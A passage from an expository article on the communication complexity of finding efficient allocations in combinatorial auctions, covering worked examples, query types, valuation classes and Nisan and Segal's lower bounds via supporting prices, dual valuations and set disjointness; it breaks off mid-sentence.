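# Communication complexity of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions

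## What a combinatorial auction must find out from its bidders

A combinatorial auction sells several different items at once and lets bidders make offers for combinations of items as well as for single ones. Governments use the format to sell radio spectrum, and companies and public bodies use it to buy freight services, bus routes and school meals. Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin formally introduced it in 1982 to allocate runway slots at congested airports, where a take-off slot is no use to an airline without a landing slot at the other end. *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022) describes an earlier example, a 1922 sale of 70 residence sites in Alameda, California. The winning bids on individual sites totalled $164,243.50, but after an appeal the seller accepted a single bid of $350,000 for all the sites.

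### Why sell the items together

A spectrum licence gives a telecommunications company the right to use a range of frequencies in a particular area. To a company building a regional network, licences for two neighbouring areas may be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Economists call such items complements. Two equal blocks of frequency in the same city are more often substitutes, meaning that the pair is worth less than the sum, because a company that already holds one block gains less from the second. Whether two licences are complements or substitutes depends on the bidder as much as on the licences, since one company may need both and its rival only one.

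Selling complements separately puts bidders at risk. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives an example with two licences. One company values the pair at 100 and either licence alone at nothing. A second company would pay 75 for either licence but wants only one. The pair ought to go to the first company. But if each licence has its own rising price, the second company stays in until both prices reach 75, and the first would have to pay 150 for a pair it values at 100. If the first company gives up halfway, it may end up paying for one useless licence, a risk that auction theorists call the exposure problem.

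Selling items separately also causes problems when the items are substitutes. In 1990 the New Zealand government sold ten nearly identical television licences in ten simultaneous sealed-bid auctions. The highest bidder in each auction paid the second-highest bid. A company that wanted one licence had to guess whether to bid high on one or low on several. One licence drew a top bid of $100,000 and sold for $6. According to Roughgarden, the whole sale raised $36 million, against a projected $250 million. The seller cannot easily solve this problem by packaging the licences in advance, because bidders may want different packages and the seller does not know which ones they want.

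### A small auction worked through

Letting bidders name their own packages removes that obstacle, but there are a great many packages to name. A bundle is any set of items, and a bidder's valuation is a function *v* that gives the monetary value of each bundle to that bidder. By convention, an empty bundle is worth nothing, and an extra item never lowers a bundle's value, because the bidder could always throw it away (the assumption of free disposal). The welfare of an allocation is the sum of the bidders' values for the bundles they receive, and an allocation is efficient if no other has greater welfare. Payments do not affect welfare, since they only move money between bidders and seller.

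Suppose two bidders compete for three licences, A, B and C. Bidder 1 needs A and B together for a network. Bidder 2 is a local firm that wants one licence and has little use for a second.

| | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Bidder 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Each licence can go to either bidder, which makes eight possible allocations. The efficient one gives A and B to bidder 1 and C to bidder 2, which yields 10 + 3 = 13. Giving everything to bidder 1 yields 11, and the other six allocations yield 6 or 7.

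The auctioneer could have reached this answer without the full table. Suppose it has learned only six of the fourteen numbers: bidder 1's values for AB, AC, BC and ABC, and bidder 2's values for C and ABC. By free disposal, no bundle is worth more than 6 to bidder 2. AC and BC are worth 3 each to bidder 1, so no single licence is worth more than 3 to bidder 1. Any other way of splitting the licences therefore has a welfare of at most 3 + 6 = 9. The remaining eight numbers (bidder 1's values for A, B and C, and bidder 2's for A, B, AB, AC and BC) could have taken any values that free disposal allows, and the same allocation would have won. Some of the six can also be approximate. For AC, the auctioneer only needs to know that bidder 1's value is at most 7.

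This saving is hard to plan because the auctioneer does not know at the start which six numbers to ask for. It matters far more as the number of items grows, because *m* items form 2^*m* − 1 non-empty bundles: 7 for three items, 1,023 for ten, and 1,073,741,823 for thirty. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, judged that no human or machine could communicate a billion numbers. A computer can now send that many easily, but somebody has to work out the values first. A person who stated one value per second would need 34 years, and each further item doubles the time.

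### Protocols and what they cost

Elicitation means asking bidders questions to find a good allocation, which need not involve learning their whole valuations. A protocol specifies who says what and when, and which allocation results. In the model used in Blumrosen and Nisan's *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* (2005), the auctioneer queries one bidder at a time, the bidder replies according to its own valuation, and the next query may depend on all the replies so far. Roughgarden's *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes participants writing their messages on a blackboard that everyone can see. Both models assume that bidders follow the rules truthfully, so they measure how much communication is needed without considering how to make bidders honest.

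Computer scientists usually measure a protocol's communication by the number of bits the participants transmit, where each bit can carry the answer to one yes-or-no question. Nisan and Segal use the sale of a single item as an illustration. Suppose two bidders each value the item between 1 and 2, and a precision of 1/1,024 is good enough. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder reports a value rounded to that precision, which takes 10 bits, for a total of 20. In an ascending auction, the price rises in steps of 1/1,024, and both bidders say "in" or "out" at each step until both are out. This can take 1,024 steps and 2,048 bits.

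The 2,048 is a worst case. If the higher of the two values is 1.1, the auction stops after about a tenth of the steps, and if the values are independent and uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, the average amount of communication is about two-thirds of the maximum. But the average depends on the probabilities assumed, and in the extreme case where everyone knows the valuations beforehand, it is zero. Most of the theorems on combinatorial auctions therefore concern the worst case.

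Economists often measure communication in real numbers instead of bits, so an exact value counts as one number however many decimal places it has. A bidder could exploit this by packing two numbers into one, alternating their digits so that 0.25 and 0.71 become 0.2751. A small change in the packed number can then greatly change the two numbers it represents. For example, 0.2000 unpacks into 0.20 and 0.00, but 0.1999 unpacks into 0.19 and 0.99. Nisan and Segal rule out this trick by defining the distance between two messages as the difference between their meanings.

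Finding an efficient allocation is a different task from verifying one. Suppose someone who knows every valuation proposes an allocation and must convince an outsider that it is efficient. In the three-licence auction, they could announce the allocation and the six numbers and have each bidder confirm its own. Computer scientists call this nondeterministic communication. Verifying never requires more communication than finding, since the announcer can always present the complete record of a protocol that finds the allocation, and each bidder then checks only the messages it would have sent. Verifying may well require less, because nobody has to ask questions to discover which numbers matter. The distinction is useful in impossibility proofs, because if even verification requires a great deal of communication, finding the allocation requires at least as much.

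### Value queries and demand queries

The most direct question an auctioneer can ask is a value query, "What is this bundle worth to you?" Asked about AB, bidder 1 answers 10. A demand query is "Which bundle would you buy at these prices?" If the prices are 4 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, bidder 1 answers AB, which gives a surplus of 10 − 8 = 2, while ABC gives 1 and every other bundle gives a loss. Bidder 2 answers C, which gives a surplus of 3 − 2 = 1, while no other bundle gives a positive surplus.

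The two answers assign every licence to exactly one bidder, which is enough to show that the allocation is efficient. At these prices no bundle gives bidder 1 a surplus above 2 or bidder 2 a surplus above 1, and the three prices add up to 10, so no allocation can have a welfare above 13. Showing this took three prices and two replies instead of six values, although the auctioneer would first have had to find the right prices.

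An example by Blumrosen and Nisan shows that an auctioneer may need far fewer demand queries than value queries. One bidder values every bundle at 2 per item, except for one hidden bundle of exactly half the items, which is worth 2 more. A second bidder, whose valuation the auctioneer already knows, values every bundle at 2 per item plus 1. The only efficient allocation gives the hidden bundle to the first bidder and the rest to the second. If the auctioneer sets a price slightly above 2 on every item, the first bidder demands the hidden bundle, so one demand query is enough to find it. With value queries, the auctioneer may have to try all but one of the half-sized bundles, and thirty items have 155,117,520 such bundles. The gap is modest in the other direction, since *mt* demand queries are enough to work out the value of any one bundle, where *t* is the number of bits in a value.

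This comparison depends on how long the queries are. A demand query with a price for each item contains only *m* numbers, but some auctions price every bundle separately, and then a single query may be as long as a whole valuation. The model also ignores how much thought a reply takes, although a bidder answering a demand query about thirty licences must, in principle, compare about a billion bundles.

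### Classes of valuation

How much the auctioneer needs to ask depends on what it can assume about the bidders' valuations. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) arranges the main assumptions into a hierarchy of valuation classes. Each class in the table contains all the classes above it, and each example falls outside the class in the row above.

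| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A bundle is worth the sum of its items | A = 2, B = 3, AB = 5 |
| Gross substitutes | Raising one item's price never reduces demand for another item | A = 10, B = 10, AB = 10 |
| Submodular | An item never adds more value when one already has more | A = 2, B = 2, C = 4, every larger bundle = 4 |
| XOS | The valuation is the maximum of several additive ones | Any one or two items = 2, all three = 3 |
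| Subadditive | Two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values | Any one item = 2, any two = 3, all three = 5 |
| General | Free disposal only | A = 10, B = 10, AB = 40 |

An example of a gross-substitutes valuation could be a shopper who would pay $10 for a blue shirt or a red one, but no more than $10 for both. Another natural example of a submodular valuation is a company that values a set of spectrum licences by the number of people they cover. Because the areas overlap, each new licence adds fewer people the more licences the company already holds. An example of a general valuation is one in which a dinner and a fine wine are worth far more together than apart.

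The steps in the middle of the table are less obvious. In the submodular example, the bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of its items' values, capped at 4. At prices of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, this bidder buys A and B, for a surplus of 3. If the price of A rises to 2, the bidder switches to C alone. This violates gross substitutes, because the bidder drops B even though its price has not changed. In the XOS example, the value is the highest of four additive valuations. Three of them each assign 2 to a different item and 0 to the others, and the fourth assigns 1 to every item. The result is not submodular, because a second item adds nothing and a third adds 1.

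No collection of additive valuations can reproduce the subadditive example, because any additive valuation that reaches 5 on all three items must put at least 10/3 on some pair, and every pair is worth only 3. Lehmann and colleagues point out that such a valuation has hidden complements. A bidder who already holds one of the items would value either of the others at 1, but the two together at 3. In the three-licence auction, bidder 2's valuation is submodular, while bidder 1's belongs only to the general class, since AB is worth 10 but A and B are worth 2 each.

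### Communication and computation

Once the bids are in, someone has to work out which of them should win. This winner determination problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect the time needed in the worst case to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. It remains hard even if each bidder wants only one particular bundle. The difficulty is then entirely in the computation, since each bidder only has to report that bundle and its value.

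Limits on communication apply even to participants with unlimited computing power, so neither faster machines nor better algorithms can remove them. Nisan and Segal judged communication to be the more serious bottleneck in practice, and noted that programs of the time could already find the best allocation for hundreds of items and thousands of bids. Later experience with computation supports their judgment. In the United States spectrum auction of 2016–17, the software had to solve thousands of NP-hard channel-assignment problems in every round, and according to Roughgarden it solved more than 99% of the relevant ones in under a minute.

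Communication is harder to assess from small examples. Six of the fourteen values were enough in the auction above, but in the worst case the amount of communication needed to find an efficient allocation grows exponentially with the number of items. A seller might accept a less efficient allocation and ask only for a guaranteed share, which is the fraction of the greatest possible welfare that a protocol secures in every case. An AI assistant that chooses among combinations of options for a person faces a related problem, since there too the question is how much of their values the person must convey before the assistant can choose well.

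## Why exact efficiency can require a price for every bundle

The proof that finding an efficient allocation can require communicating exponentially many numbers is about prices, and the question behind it predates combinatorial auctions. In the first half of the twentieth century, economists debated whether a central planner could allocate resources as well as a market does. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no planner could gather the necessary information, because so much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and is known only to the people on the spot. A shipper, for instance, may earn a living from knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half-empty. With prices, people don't have to share everything they know. If tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether someone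 has discovered a new use for tin or a source of supply has disappeared.

Hayek compared markets with central planning, which left open whether another arrangement could work with even less communication. To answer that, economists needed a definition that covered any arrangement, and Leonid Hurwicz supplied one in 1960. According to *Popular information* on the Nobel Prize website, he defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to one another or to a message centre, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome.

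In the 1970s Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, applied this approach to economies with divisible goods and convex preferences, meaning roughly that people prefer a mixture of goods to a large amount of one. They showed that using prices is the most concise way to verify that an allocation is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, says this takes *n*(*m* − 1) numbers for *n* people and *m* goods: *m* − 1 relative prices, and *m* − 1 quantities for every person but one. For two people and thirty goods that is 58 numbers, whereas fully describing their preferences would take infinitely many.

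These results do not carry over to spectrum licences, because licences are indivisible and complements violate convexity. The earlier work also considered only protocols whose messages vary continuously with people's preferences, which excludes a protocol that announces who gets which licence. And in a combinatorial auction, there may be no prices for individual items that support the efficient allocation.

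### Prices that support an allocation

The exposure problem is an example of this. Company 1 values the pair of licences at 100 and a single licence at nothing, while company 2 would pay 75 for either one. The pair should go to company 1. But each licence must be priced at 75 or more to deter company 2, so the pair would cost at least 150, which is more than company 1 would pay.

Prices can still do the job if they apply to whole bundles and differ between bidders:

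| | Price of one licence | Price of both |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Company 2 | 75 | 80 |

At these prices company 1 prefers the pair, which gives it a surplus of 10, while a single licence would give it a loss of 10. Company 2 cannot do better than buy nothing. The seller also does best under this allocation, since selling the pair to company 1 raises 90, compared with 85 from splitting the licences and 80 from selling both to company 2.

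This is the sense in which Nisan and Segal use the word "prices". Let *pᵢ*(*S*) be the price of bundle *S* to bidder *i*. The prices support an allocation that gives bundle *S*₁ to bidder 1, *S*₂ to bidder 2 and so on if they satisfy two conditions:

(1) *vᵢ*(*Sᵢ*) − *pᵢ*(*Sᵢ*) ≥ *vᵢ*(*T*) − *pᵢ*(*T*), for every bidder *i* and every bundle *T*

(2) *p*₁(*S*₁) + … + *pₙ*(*Sₙ*) ≥ *p*₁(*T*₁) + … + *pₙ*(*Tₙ*), for every other allocation (*T*₁, …, *Tₙ*)

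Prices and an allocation form a price equilibrium if no bidder would rather have a different bundle at those prices and no other allocation would bring the seller more revenue. Nobody has to pay these prices, which serve only as evidence that the allocation is efficient.

Together, the two conditions prove that no other allocation has greater welfare. When we sum the first condition over all bidders, with *T* = *Tᵢ* for bidder *i*, and add the second, the prices cancel, leaving *v*₁(*S*₁) + … + *vₙ*(*Sₙ*) ≥ *v*₁(*T*₁) + … + *vₙ*(*Tₙ*). Economists call this result the first welfare theorem.

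Supporting prices also exist for every efficient allocation. If each bidder is charged what each bundle is worth to it, every bidder is indifferent between all bundles and the seller's revenue equals welfare. But setting those prices requires knowing all the valuations, which are enough to work out the best allocation without prices. Neither fact shows that an auctioneer needs prices, since a protocol might find the efficient allocation in some other way.

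### Why no protocol can avoid them

Nisan and Segal proved that if a protocol always finds an efficient allocation, an outsider who reads the complete record of its messages can calculate prices that support that allocation, whatever questions the protocol asks.

Segal illustrates this with one item and two bidders, each of whom values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Bidder 1 first says "low" (0 or 1) or "high" (2 or 3). Bidder 2 then names the winner, taking the item after "low" if they value it at 1 or more, and after "high" only if they value it at 3. These two bits are enough to find an efficient allocation, and nobody mentions a price. But if bidder 1 says "high" and wins, an outsider can infer that bidder 1's value is at least 2 and bidder 2's is at most 2, so a price of 2 supports the allocation. The other three message sequences imply prices of 0, 1 and 3 in the same way.

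If two pairs of valuations lead to the same record, then swapping bidder 2's valuations between the pairs leads to that record too. The general proof depends on this property. It holds because each bidder knows only its own valuation and the messages so far, so whether a bidder would have sent its part of a given record depends on its own valuation alone. For example, after "high, bidder 1 wins", bidder 1's value may be 2 or 3 and bidder 2's may be 0, 1 or 2, and all six combinations are possible. Mathematicians call a set of pairs with this property a product set, and computer scientists call it a rectangle.

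Now take any protocol that always finds an efficient allocation, and one complete record of its messages. Let *Rᵢ* be the set of valuations that bidder *i* might have, given the record, and let *Sᵢ* be the bundle that bidder *i* receives. For each bundle *T*, define the price as

*pᵢ*(*T*) = the largest value of *w*(*T*) − *w*(*Sᵢ*) among all valuations *w* in *Rᵢ*

(or the least upper bound, if there is no largest value). This is the most that bidder *i* could gain by exchanging its assigned bundle for *T*, as far as an outsider can tell. The assigned bundle has a price of 0, and smaller bundles may have negative prices. Negative prices do no harm because adding the same amount to all of one bidder's prices affects neither condition.

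The first condition holds because a bidder's actual gain from switching to *T* cannot exceed the largest possible gain, which is what the switch would cost. For the second condition, the revenue from any other allocation is the sum of the bidders' largest possible gains from moving to it. Since the record corresponds to a product set, the valuations that produce these gains could all occur together, and the protocol would then have produced the same record and the same allocation. The assigned allocation must therefore be efficient for these valuations too, so the gains cannot add up to more than 0. The assigned allocation's revenue is 0, so no other allocation brings in more.

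David Parkes had proved a similar result for protocols that use a restricted language. Nisan and Segal's version has no such restriction, so it also covers auctions designed to find efficient allocations without discovering prices.

Demand queries, which quote prices and ask bidders what they would buy, can be a slow way to find an efficient allocation. Segal describes a class of valuations for which one protocol finds the efficient allocation with a number of bits proportional to the number of items, while any protocol limited to demand queries needs exponentially many queries. The record of the faster protocol still determines supporting prices, even though demand queries are a poor way to find them.

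### A bidder and its mirror image

In the divisible economies that Hurwicz studied, one price per good is enough to support an efficient allocation. Nisan and Segal showed that a few simple price lists are not enough in a combinatorial auction with unrestricted valuations. Every list of bundle prices is needed in some case, provided that larger bundles never cost less than the smaller ones they contain.

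Their argument pairs each valuation with a kind of mirror image. Let *M* be the set of all items and *M*\\*S* the items that are not in *S*. The dual of a valuation *v* is

*ṽ*(*S*) = *v*(*M*) − *v*(*M*\\*S*)

To a bidder with the dual valuation *ṽ*, a bundle *S* is worth what a bidder with valuation *v* would lose by giving up *S* from the full set *M*. Suppose bidder 1 has valuation *v* and receives *S*, while bidder 2 has valuation *ṽ* and receives the rest. Their combined welfare is *v*(*S*) + *v*(*M*) − *v*(*S*) = *v*(*M*). This total doesn't depend on *S*, so every allocation is equally good.

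With two items, let *v*(A) = 2, *v*(B) = 3 and *v*(AB) = 7. The dual is then *ṽ*(A) = 7 − 3 = 4, *ṽ*(B) = 7 − 2 = 5 and *ṽ*(AB) = 7. The items are complements for the first bidder, because 7 is more than 2 + 3, and substitutes for the second, because 7 is less than 4 + 5. All four allocations have a welfare of 7.

Raising the first bidder's value for A to 2.5 gives a new valuation *w*. Its dual has *w̃*(A) = 4, *w̃*(B) = 4.5 and *w̃*(AB) = 7, and *w* and *w̃* again make every allocation worth 7. Any allocation is therefore efficient for either pair, (*v*, *ṽ*) or (*w*, *w̃*). But if a protocol ended with the same record for both pairs, the product property would require it to end with that record for the exchanged pairs, (*v*, *w̃*) and (*w*, *ṽ*), as well. The table gives the welfare of each allocation for the original and exchanged pairs.

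| Bidder 1 gets | Bidder 2 gets | *v* and *ṽ* | *w* and *w̃* | *w* and *ṽ* | *v* and *w̃* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AB | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A | B | 7 | 7 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| B | A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| AB | Nothing | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The only efficient allocation for *w* and *ṽ* gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, but that is the only inefficient allocation for *v* and *w̃*. The same record always leads to the same allocation, and no allocation is efficient in both cases, so the two original pairs must produce different records.

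Nisan and Segal (2002), in *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems*, an early draft of the 2006 paper, used this exchange of partners to prove the general case. Suppose that (*v*, *ṽ*) and (*w*, *w̃*) share a record, and that the resulting allocation gives *S* to bidder 1. If bidder 1 has *v* and bidder 2 has *w̃*, the welfare from giving any bundle *T* to bidder 1 is *v*(*T*) + *w*(*M*) − *w*(*T*), so efficiency requires *S* to maximise *v*(*T*) − *w*(*T*). If bidder 1 has *w* and bidder 2 has *ṽ*, efficiency requires *S* to minimise the same difference. *S* can do both only if the difference is the same for every bundle. Since it is zero for the empty bundle, it is zero for every bundle, and *v* and *w* are the same valuation.

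Prices lead to the same conclusion. When every allocation is equally good, bidder 1's price list is unique up to a constant added to every price. Total welfare is the sum of the seller's revenue and the bidders' surpluses. If welfare is the same for every allocation and the chosen one maximises revenue, it minimises the bidders' combined surplus. But it must also maximise each bidder's own surplus. Both can hold only if each bidder's surplus is the same for every bundle, so each price must equal the bidder's value plus a constant. In the example, once the empty bundle has a price of 0, bidder 1's prices must be 2 for A, 3 for B and 7 for AB. Any valuation can serve as *v*, so any such list may be the only one that works.

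### Counting the numbers

A protocol therefore needs a different record for every valuation that bidder 1 might have. Describing a valuation takes 2^*m* − 1 numbers, constrained only by free disposal, and the record must contain at least as many. Packing several numbers into one does not reduce this minimum, because messages with similar meanings must come from similar valuations, as Nisan and Segal show.

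The communication required is also exponential when measured in bits. Suppose values can only be multiples of 1/1,023 between 0 and 1, which gives 1,024 possible values. Consider the valuations in which every bundle of fewer than half the items is worth 0 and every bundle of more than half is worth 1. Each bundle of exactly half the items can then independently have any of the 1,024 values, so each adds 10 bits. With ten items there are 252 such bundles, and the protocol needs at least 2,520 bits. With thirty items the minimum is about 1.55 billion bits, or 194 megabytes.

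For two bidders the bound is essentially tight, because a simple protocol achieves it. Bidder 1 announces its whole valuation, which takes 2^*m* − 1 numbers, and bidder 2 computes and announces the best allocation, which takes one bit per item and no real numbers. So in the worst case, the most an auctioneer can save by choosing questions well is the second bidder's valuation.

With more than two bidders, the lower bound remains valid because the extra bidders might value everything at zero, but it may be far too low. A protocol in which all bidders but one announce their valuations and the last bidder chooses uses (*n* − 1)(2^*m* − 1) numbers. Nisan and Segal credit Moshe Babaioff with observing that this is sometimes more than verification requires. At most *m* bidders can receive anything, so an efficient allocation never needs to give a bundle to someone whose value for it is outside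 the *m* highest. Announcing those *m* values for each bundle, and who holds them, is therefore enough to verify efficiency. With 100 bidders and ten items, this reduces the total from 101,277 numbers to 10,230, while the lower bound is only 1,023. Nisan and Segal left the exact requirement for more than two bidders as an open problem.

The obstacle is that bidders care only about their own bundles. If each bidder could also care about who gets the remaining items, its valuation would assign a separate value to each of the *n*^*m* allocations. Segal shows that exact efficiency would then require communicating (*n* − 1)(*n*^*m* − 1) numbers, which equals 2^*m* − 1 for two bidders. When three or more bidders care only about their own bundles, far fewer combinations of valuations make every allocation equally good, so the argument gives a much weaker lower bound.

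### Honest bidders and verification

The proof does not depend on bidders trying to manipulate the auction. Segal notes that they could just as well be computers that follow their programs. Nisan and Segal's result therefore shows that supporting prices are necessary even when everybody is honest. In practice, bidders may misstate their values to get a better deal, and giving them a reason to be honest can only add to the communication required.

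The bound also applies to verifying that an allocation is efficient. The proof requires only that each bidder accept or reject an announcement according to its own valuation, which is enough to produce a product set. For two bidders, verifying an efficient allocation therefore takes as many numbers as finding one. This is unusual, because in some other allocation problems verification takes exponentially fewer bits than finding an allocation does.

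The bound on verification also applies to auctions that ask questions in stages. When Nisan and Segal wrote their first draft, several economists and computer scientists had recently proposed ascending auctions in which bidders state values only for bundles that earlier rounds have shown to be relevant. Such an auction may well need less communication than asking for every value at once. But its complete record would be enough to verify the result, so in the worst case that record too must contain 2^*m* − 1 numbers.

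### From prices to budget sets

In a 2007 paper, Segal extended the theorem to decisions that need not involve money. He replaced prices with budget sets, giving each person a set of alternatives. A proposed outcome passes the test if nobody prefers anything in their own budget set to it. Bundle prices are one way to describe such a set, since they determine what a bidder can have and how much money it would have left.

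As in the earlier construction, budget sets can be derived from the record of a protocol. A person's budget set contains every alternative that is no better for them than the proposed outcome under every preference consistent with the record. Segal proved that a protocol must reveal supporting budget sets whenever these sets are always enough to show that the outcome meets the goal. The result applies to efficiency, approximate efficiency, envy-free allocations, and stable matchings between workers and firms, in which no group would do better by making its own arrangements.

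Some goals cannot be verified with prices. Suppose a rule gives an item to the bidder with the higher value and requires that bidder to pay the other bidder half of that value, so that both end up equally well off. If the winner's value rises, the old prices still support the same outcome even though the rule now requires a larger payment, so no set of prices can verify that the payment is right.

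Revealing budget sets sometimes takes little communication. A firm that hires several workers may have preferences over every group of them, and 1,000 workers form 2^1,000 groups. But to verify that a matching is stable, it is enough to specify, for each pair of a firm and a worker, which of the two has the other in its budget set. With 100 firms, this takes about 100,000 bits, plus a few thousand for the matching itself. Combinatorial auctions are harder because every bundle may need its own price, and no shorter description covers all cases.

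### A worst case made of ties

The bound comes from situations in which all allocations are equally good. An auctioneer who knew that the bidders had valuations *v* and *ṽ* could allocate the items at random and the result would be efficient. The auctioneer needs precise information only because very similar pairs of valuations, such as *w* and *ṽ*, have a single best allocation.

When one allocation is clearly best, the prices need not be so exact. In a supporting list, the price of A to bidder 1 has to be 2 for *v* and *ṽ*, but it can be anything from 2 to 2.5 for *w* and *ṽ*, where the best allocation wins by 0.5. A wider margin allows a wider range of prices, so rougher answers from the bidders are enough. In the three-licence auction, where the best allocation yielded 13 and the next best 11, six of the fourteen values were enough, and some of those could be approximate.

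The harm from a mistake also depends on the margin. If *w*(A) were 2.001 instead of 2.5, the protocol would still need separate records for the two pairs, but choosing wrongly would lose only 0.001 out of about 7. The bound of 2^*m* − 1 numbers applies to protocols that must avoid even such small mistakes, so it does not by itself establish how much communication a seller needs to secure, say, 99% of the greatest welfare.

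Nisan and Segal's theorem also concerns protocols that are never wrong, a requirement that can matter a great deal. In an example from Segal's survey, a town of 1,000 people is considering a project that costs just under 500. Each resident independently values it at 1 with probability 60% and at 0 otherwise. About 600 residents will want the project, and the chance that fewer than 500 do is tiny, so the town can build it without asking anyone and almost certainly be right. Proving that the decision is right is much harder, because somebody would have to identify 500 residents who would each pay 1. When a good guess is available, finding supporting prices may therefore take far more communication than the added certainty justifies.

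Finally, the proof assumes that bidder 2 could have the dual of any valuation bidder 1 has. If the auctioneer knows that both bidders regard the items as substitutes, the pair *v* and *ṽ* in the example cannot occur, because *v* treats A and B as complements. For gross-substitutes valuations, one price per item is enough to support an efficient allocation. Nisan and Segal compared their result to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule meets a certain set of reasonable requirements for all possible preferences. People kept voting after Arrow's theorem, but researchers began to ask which rules work well for which kinds of preferences. Nisan and Segal argued that anyone who proposes a combinatorial auction should likewise have to specify the valuations for which it works.

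## What approximation and averaging save when values are unrestricted

Sellers rarely need the best allocation, but when valuations are unrestricted, even a modest approximation guarantee can take exponentially many bits. Nisan and Segal showed this using cases in which every wrong choice causes a large loss. The lower bound for exact efficiency had relied on near-ties, so it did not rule out far less communication for a seller who tolerated small losses.

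### Why half is cheap and anything more is expensive

With *n* bidders, the seller can secure at least 1/*n* of the greatest possible welfare with very little communication, as Roughgarden explains. The seller asks each bidder what all the items together are worth to it, and gives everything to the bidder with the highest answer. For two bidders, this means two numbers are enough to secure half. The guarantee holds because some bidder must account for at least 1/*n* of the total welfare in the best allocation, and by free disposal that bidder values the full set at least as highly as the bundle it receives there.

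To see what guaranteeing a larger share requires, suppose that each bidder values every bundle at either 0 or 1. Four licences, A, B, C and D, are for sale. Bidder 1 values AB, AC and any bundle of three or more licences at 1. Bidder 2 does the same for AB, AC, AD, BC and any bundle of three or more. However the seller divides the four licences, exactly one bidder gets a bundle it values at 1, so welfare is always 1. Now suppose that bidder 2 also values CD at 1. Giving AB to bidder 1 and CD to bidder 2 then yields welfare of 2, while every other division still yields 1. To guarantee more than half of the greatest possible welfare, the seller has to find that one allocation.

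For valuations of this kind, guaranteeing more than half is the same as guaranteeing exact efficiency, so the argument from mirror-image valuations applies again. Bidder 2 starts with the dual of bidder 1's valuation, and a protocol needs a different record for every possible valuation of bidder 1. As in the earlier count, only the bundles of exactly half the items need to vary, and each of them can now be worth 0 or 1. There are C(*m*, *m*/2) such bundles and so 2^C(*m*, *m*/2) valuations, and telling them apart takes at least C(*m*, *m*/2) bits.

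Four items require 6 bits, but forty require 137,846,528,820, or about 17 gigabytes. Nisan and Segal calculated that at 200 keystrokes per minute and 8 bits per keystroke, the bidders would have to type continuously for 164 years. They concluded that any auction design for this many items would either take prohibitively long in some cases or, if the seller stopped it early, guarantee no better result than selling a single bundle.

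A gigabit connection could carry the same data in under two and a half minutes, so the typing figure reflects how fast people type more than how fast networks are. But even a fast network soon becomes insufficient as items are added, because every two more items roughly quadruple the total. With eighty items, the same connection would need 3.4 million years.

### Set disjointness

With more than two bidders, the bound still applies to shares above half, because the extra bidders might value everything at zero. It does not cover shares between 1/*n* and 1/2. For those, Nisan and Segal used set disjointness, a standard hard problem in communication complexity. Two people each hold a list drawn from the same possible entries, such as the days they are free, and must determine whether any entry is on both lists.

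In the version for *n* people and *d* days, either there is a day when everyone is free or no two people share a free day, and they have to find out which. Roughgarden gives a short proof of a bound due to Jaikumar Radhakrishnan and Venkatesh Srinivasan. The proof counts the cases in which no two people share a free day. In these cases, at most one of the *n* people is free on each day, which leaves *n* + 1 possibilities per day and (*n* + 1)^*d* cases in total.

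As in an auction, the cases that lead to the same record form a product set, so combining people's lists from different cases leads to that record too. For each day, somebody must therefore be busy on that day in all the cases that share a record. Otherwise some combination of lists would leave everybody free on that day, and the protocol would give the wrong answer. This leaves at most *n* possibilities per day, so one record covers at most *n*^*d* cases. The protocol therefore needs at least (1 + 1/*n*)^*d* records, which takes *d* log₂(1 + 1/*n*) bits. For three people and 365 days, that is 152 bits.

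### From free days to bundles

The next step is to build an auction in which finding a good allocation would reveal whether the bidders share a free day. Each day is assigned its own way of dividing all the items among the bidders. Any bidder's part of one division must overlap with every other bidder's part of every other division. With four items and two bidders, three divisions have this property:

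| Day | Bidder 1's part | Bidder 2's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | CD |
| 2 | AC | BD |
| 3 | AD | BC |

A bidder values a bundle at 1 if it contains that bidder's part for one of its free days, and at 0 otherwise. If bidder 1 is free on days 1 and 2, it wants AB or AC. If bidder 2 is free on days 2 and 3, it wants BD or BC. Both are free on day 2, so the division for that day, AC and BD, satisfies both. If bidder 2 were free only on day 3, it would want BC, which overlaps with both AB and AC, so the seller could satisfy only one bidder.

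With *n* bidders, the greatest possible welfare is *n* if they all share a free day and at most 1 if no two of them do. A protocol that guarantees more than 1/*n* of the greatest welfare must achieve a welfare above 1 whenever *n* is possible, so its result shows whether there is a shared day. The bidders can derive these valuations from their lists without communicating. Allocating the items this well must therefore take at least as much communication as comparing the lists.

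If there is a shared day, someone who knew it could name it, and everyone else could check. It takes many bits only to establish that there is no shared day. Allowing occasional errors doesn't help much. Roughgarden notes that randomized protocols that sometimes give the wrong answer still need a number of bits proportional to *d*/*n*.

### Putting numbers into the bound

The strength of the result depends on how many suitable divisions exist. For more than two bidders, Nisan and Segal found them by dividing the items at random. The chance that a particular item falls into both of two given parts is 1/*n*², so the chance that the two parts have no item in common is less than *e*^(−*m*/*n*²). If this is small enough, a large collection of random divisions has some chance of containing no such pair, which proves that a suitable collection exists. The method yields about *e*^(*m*/(2*n*²))/*n*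 divisions. Combining this with a slightly looser form of the disjointness bound, Nisan and Segal showed that guaranteeing more than 1/*n* takes at least

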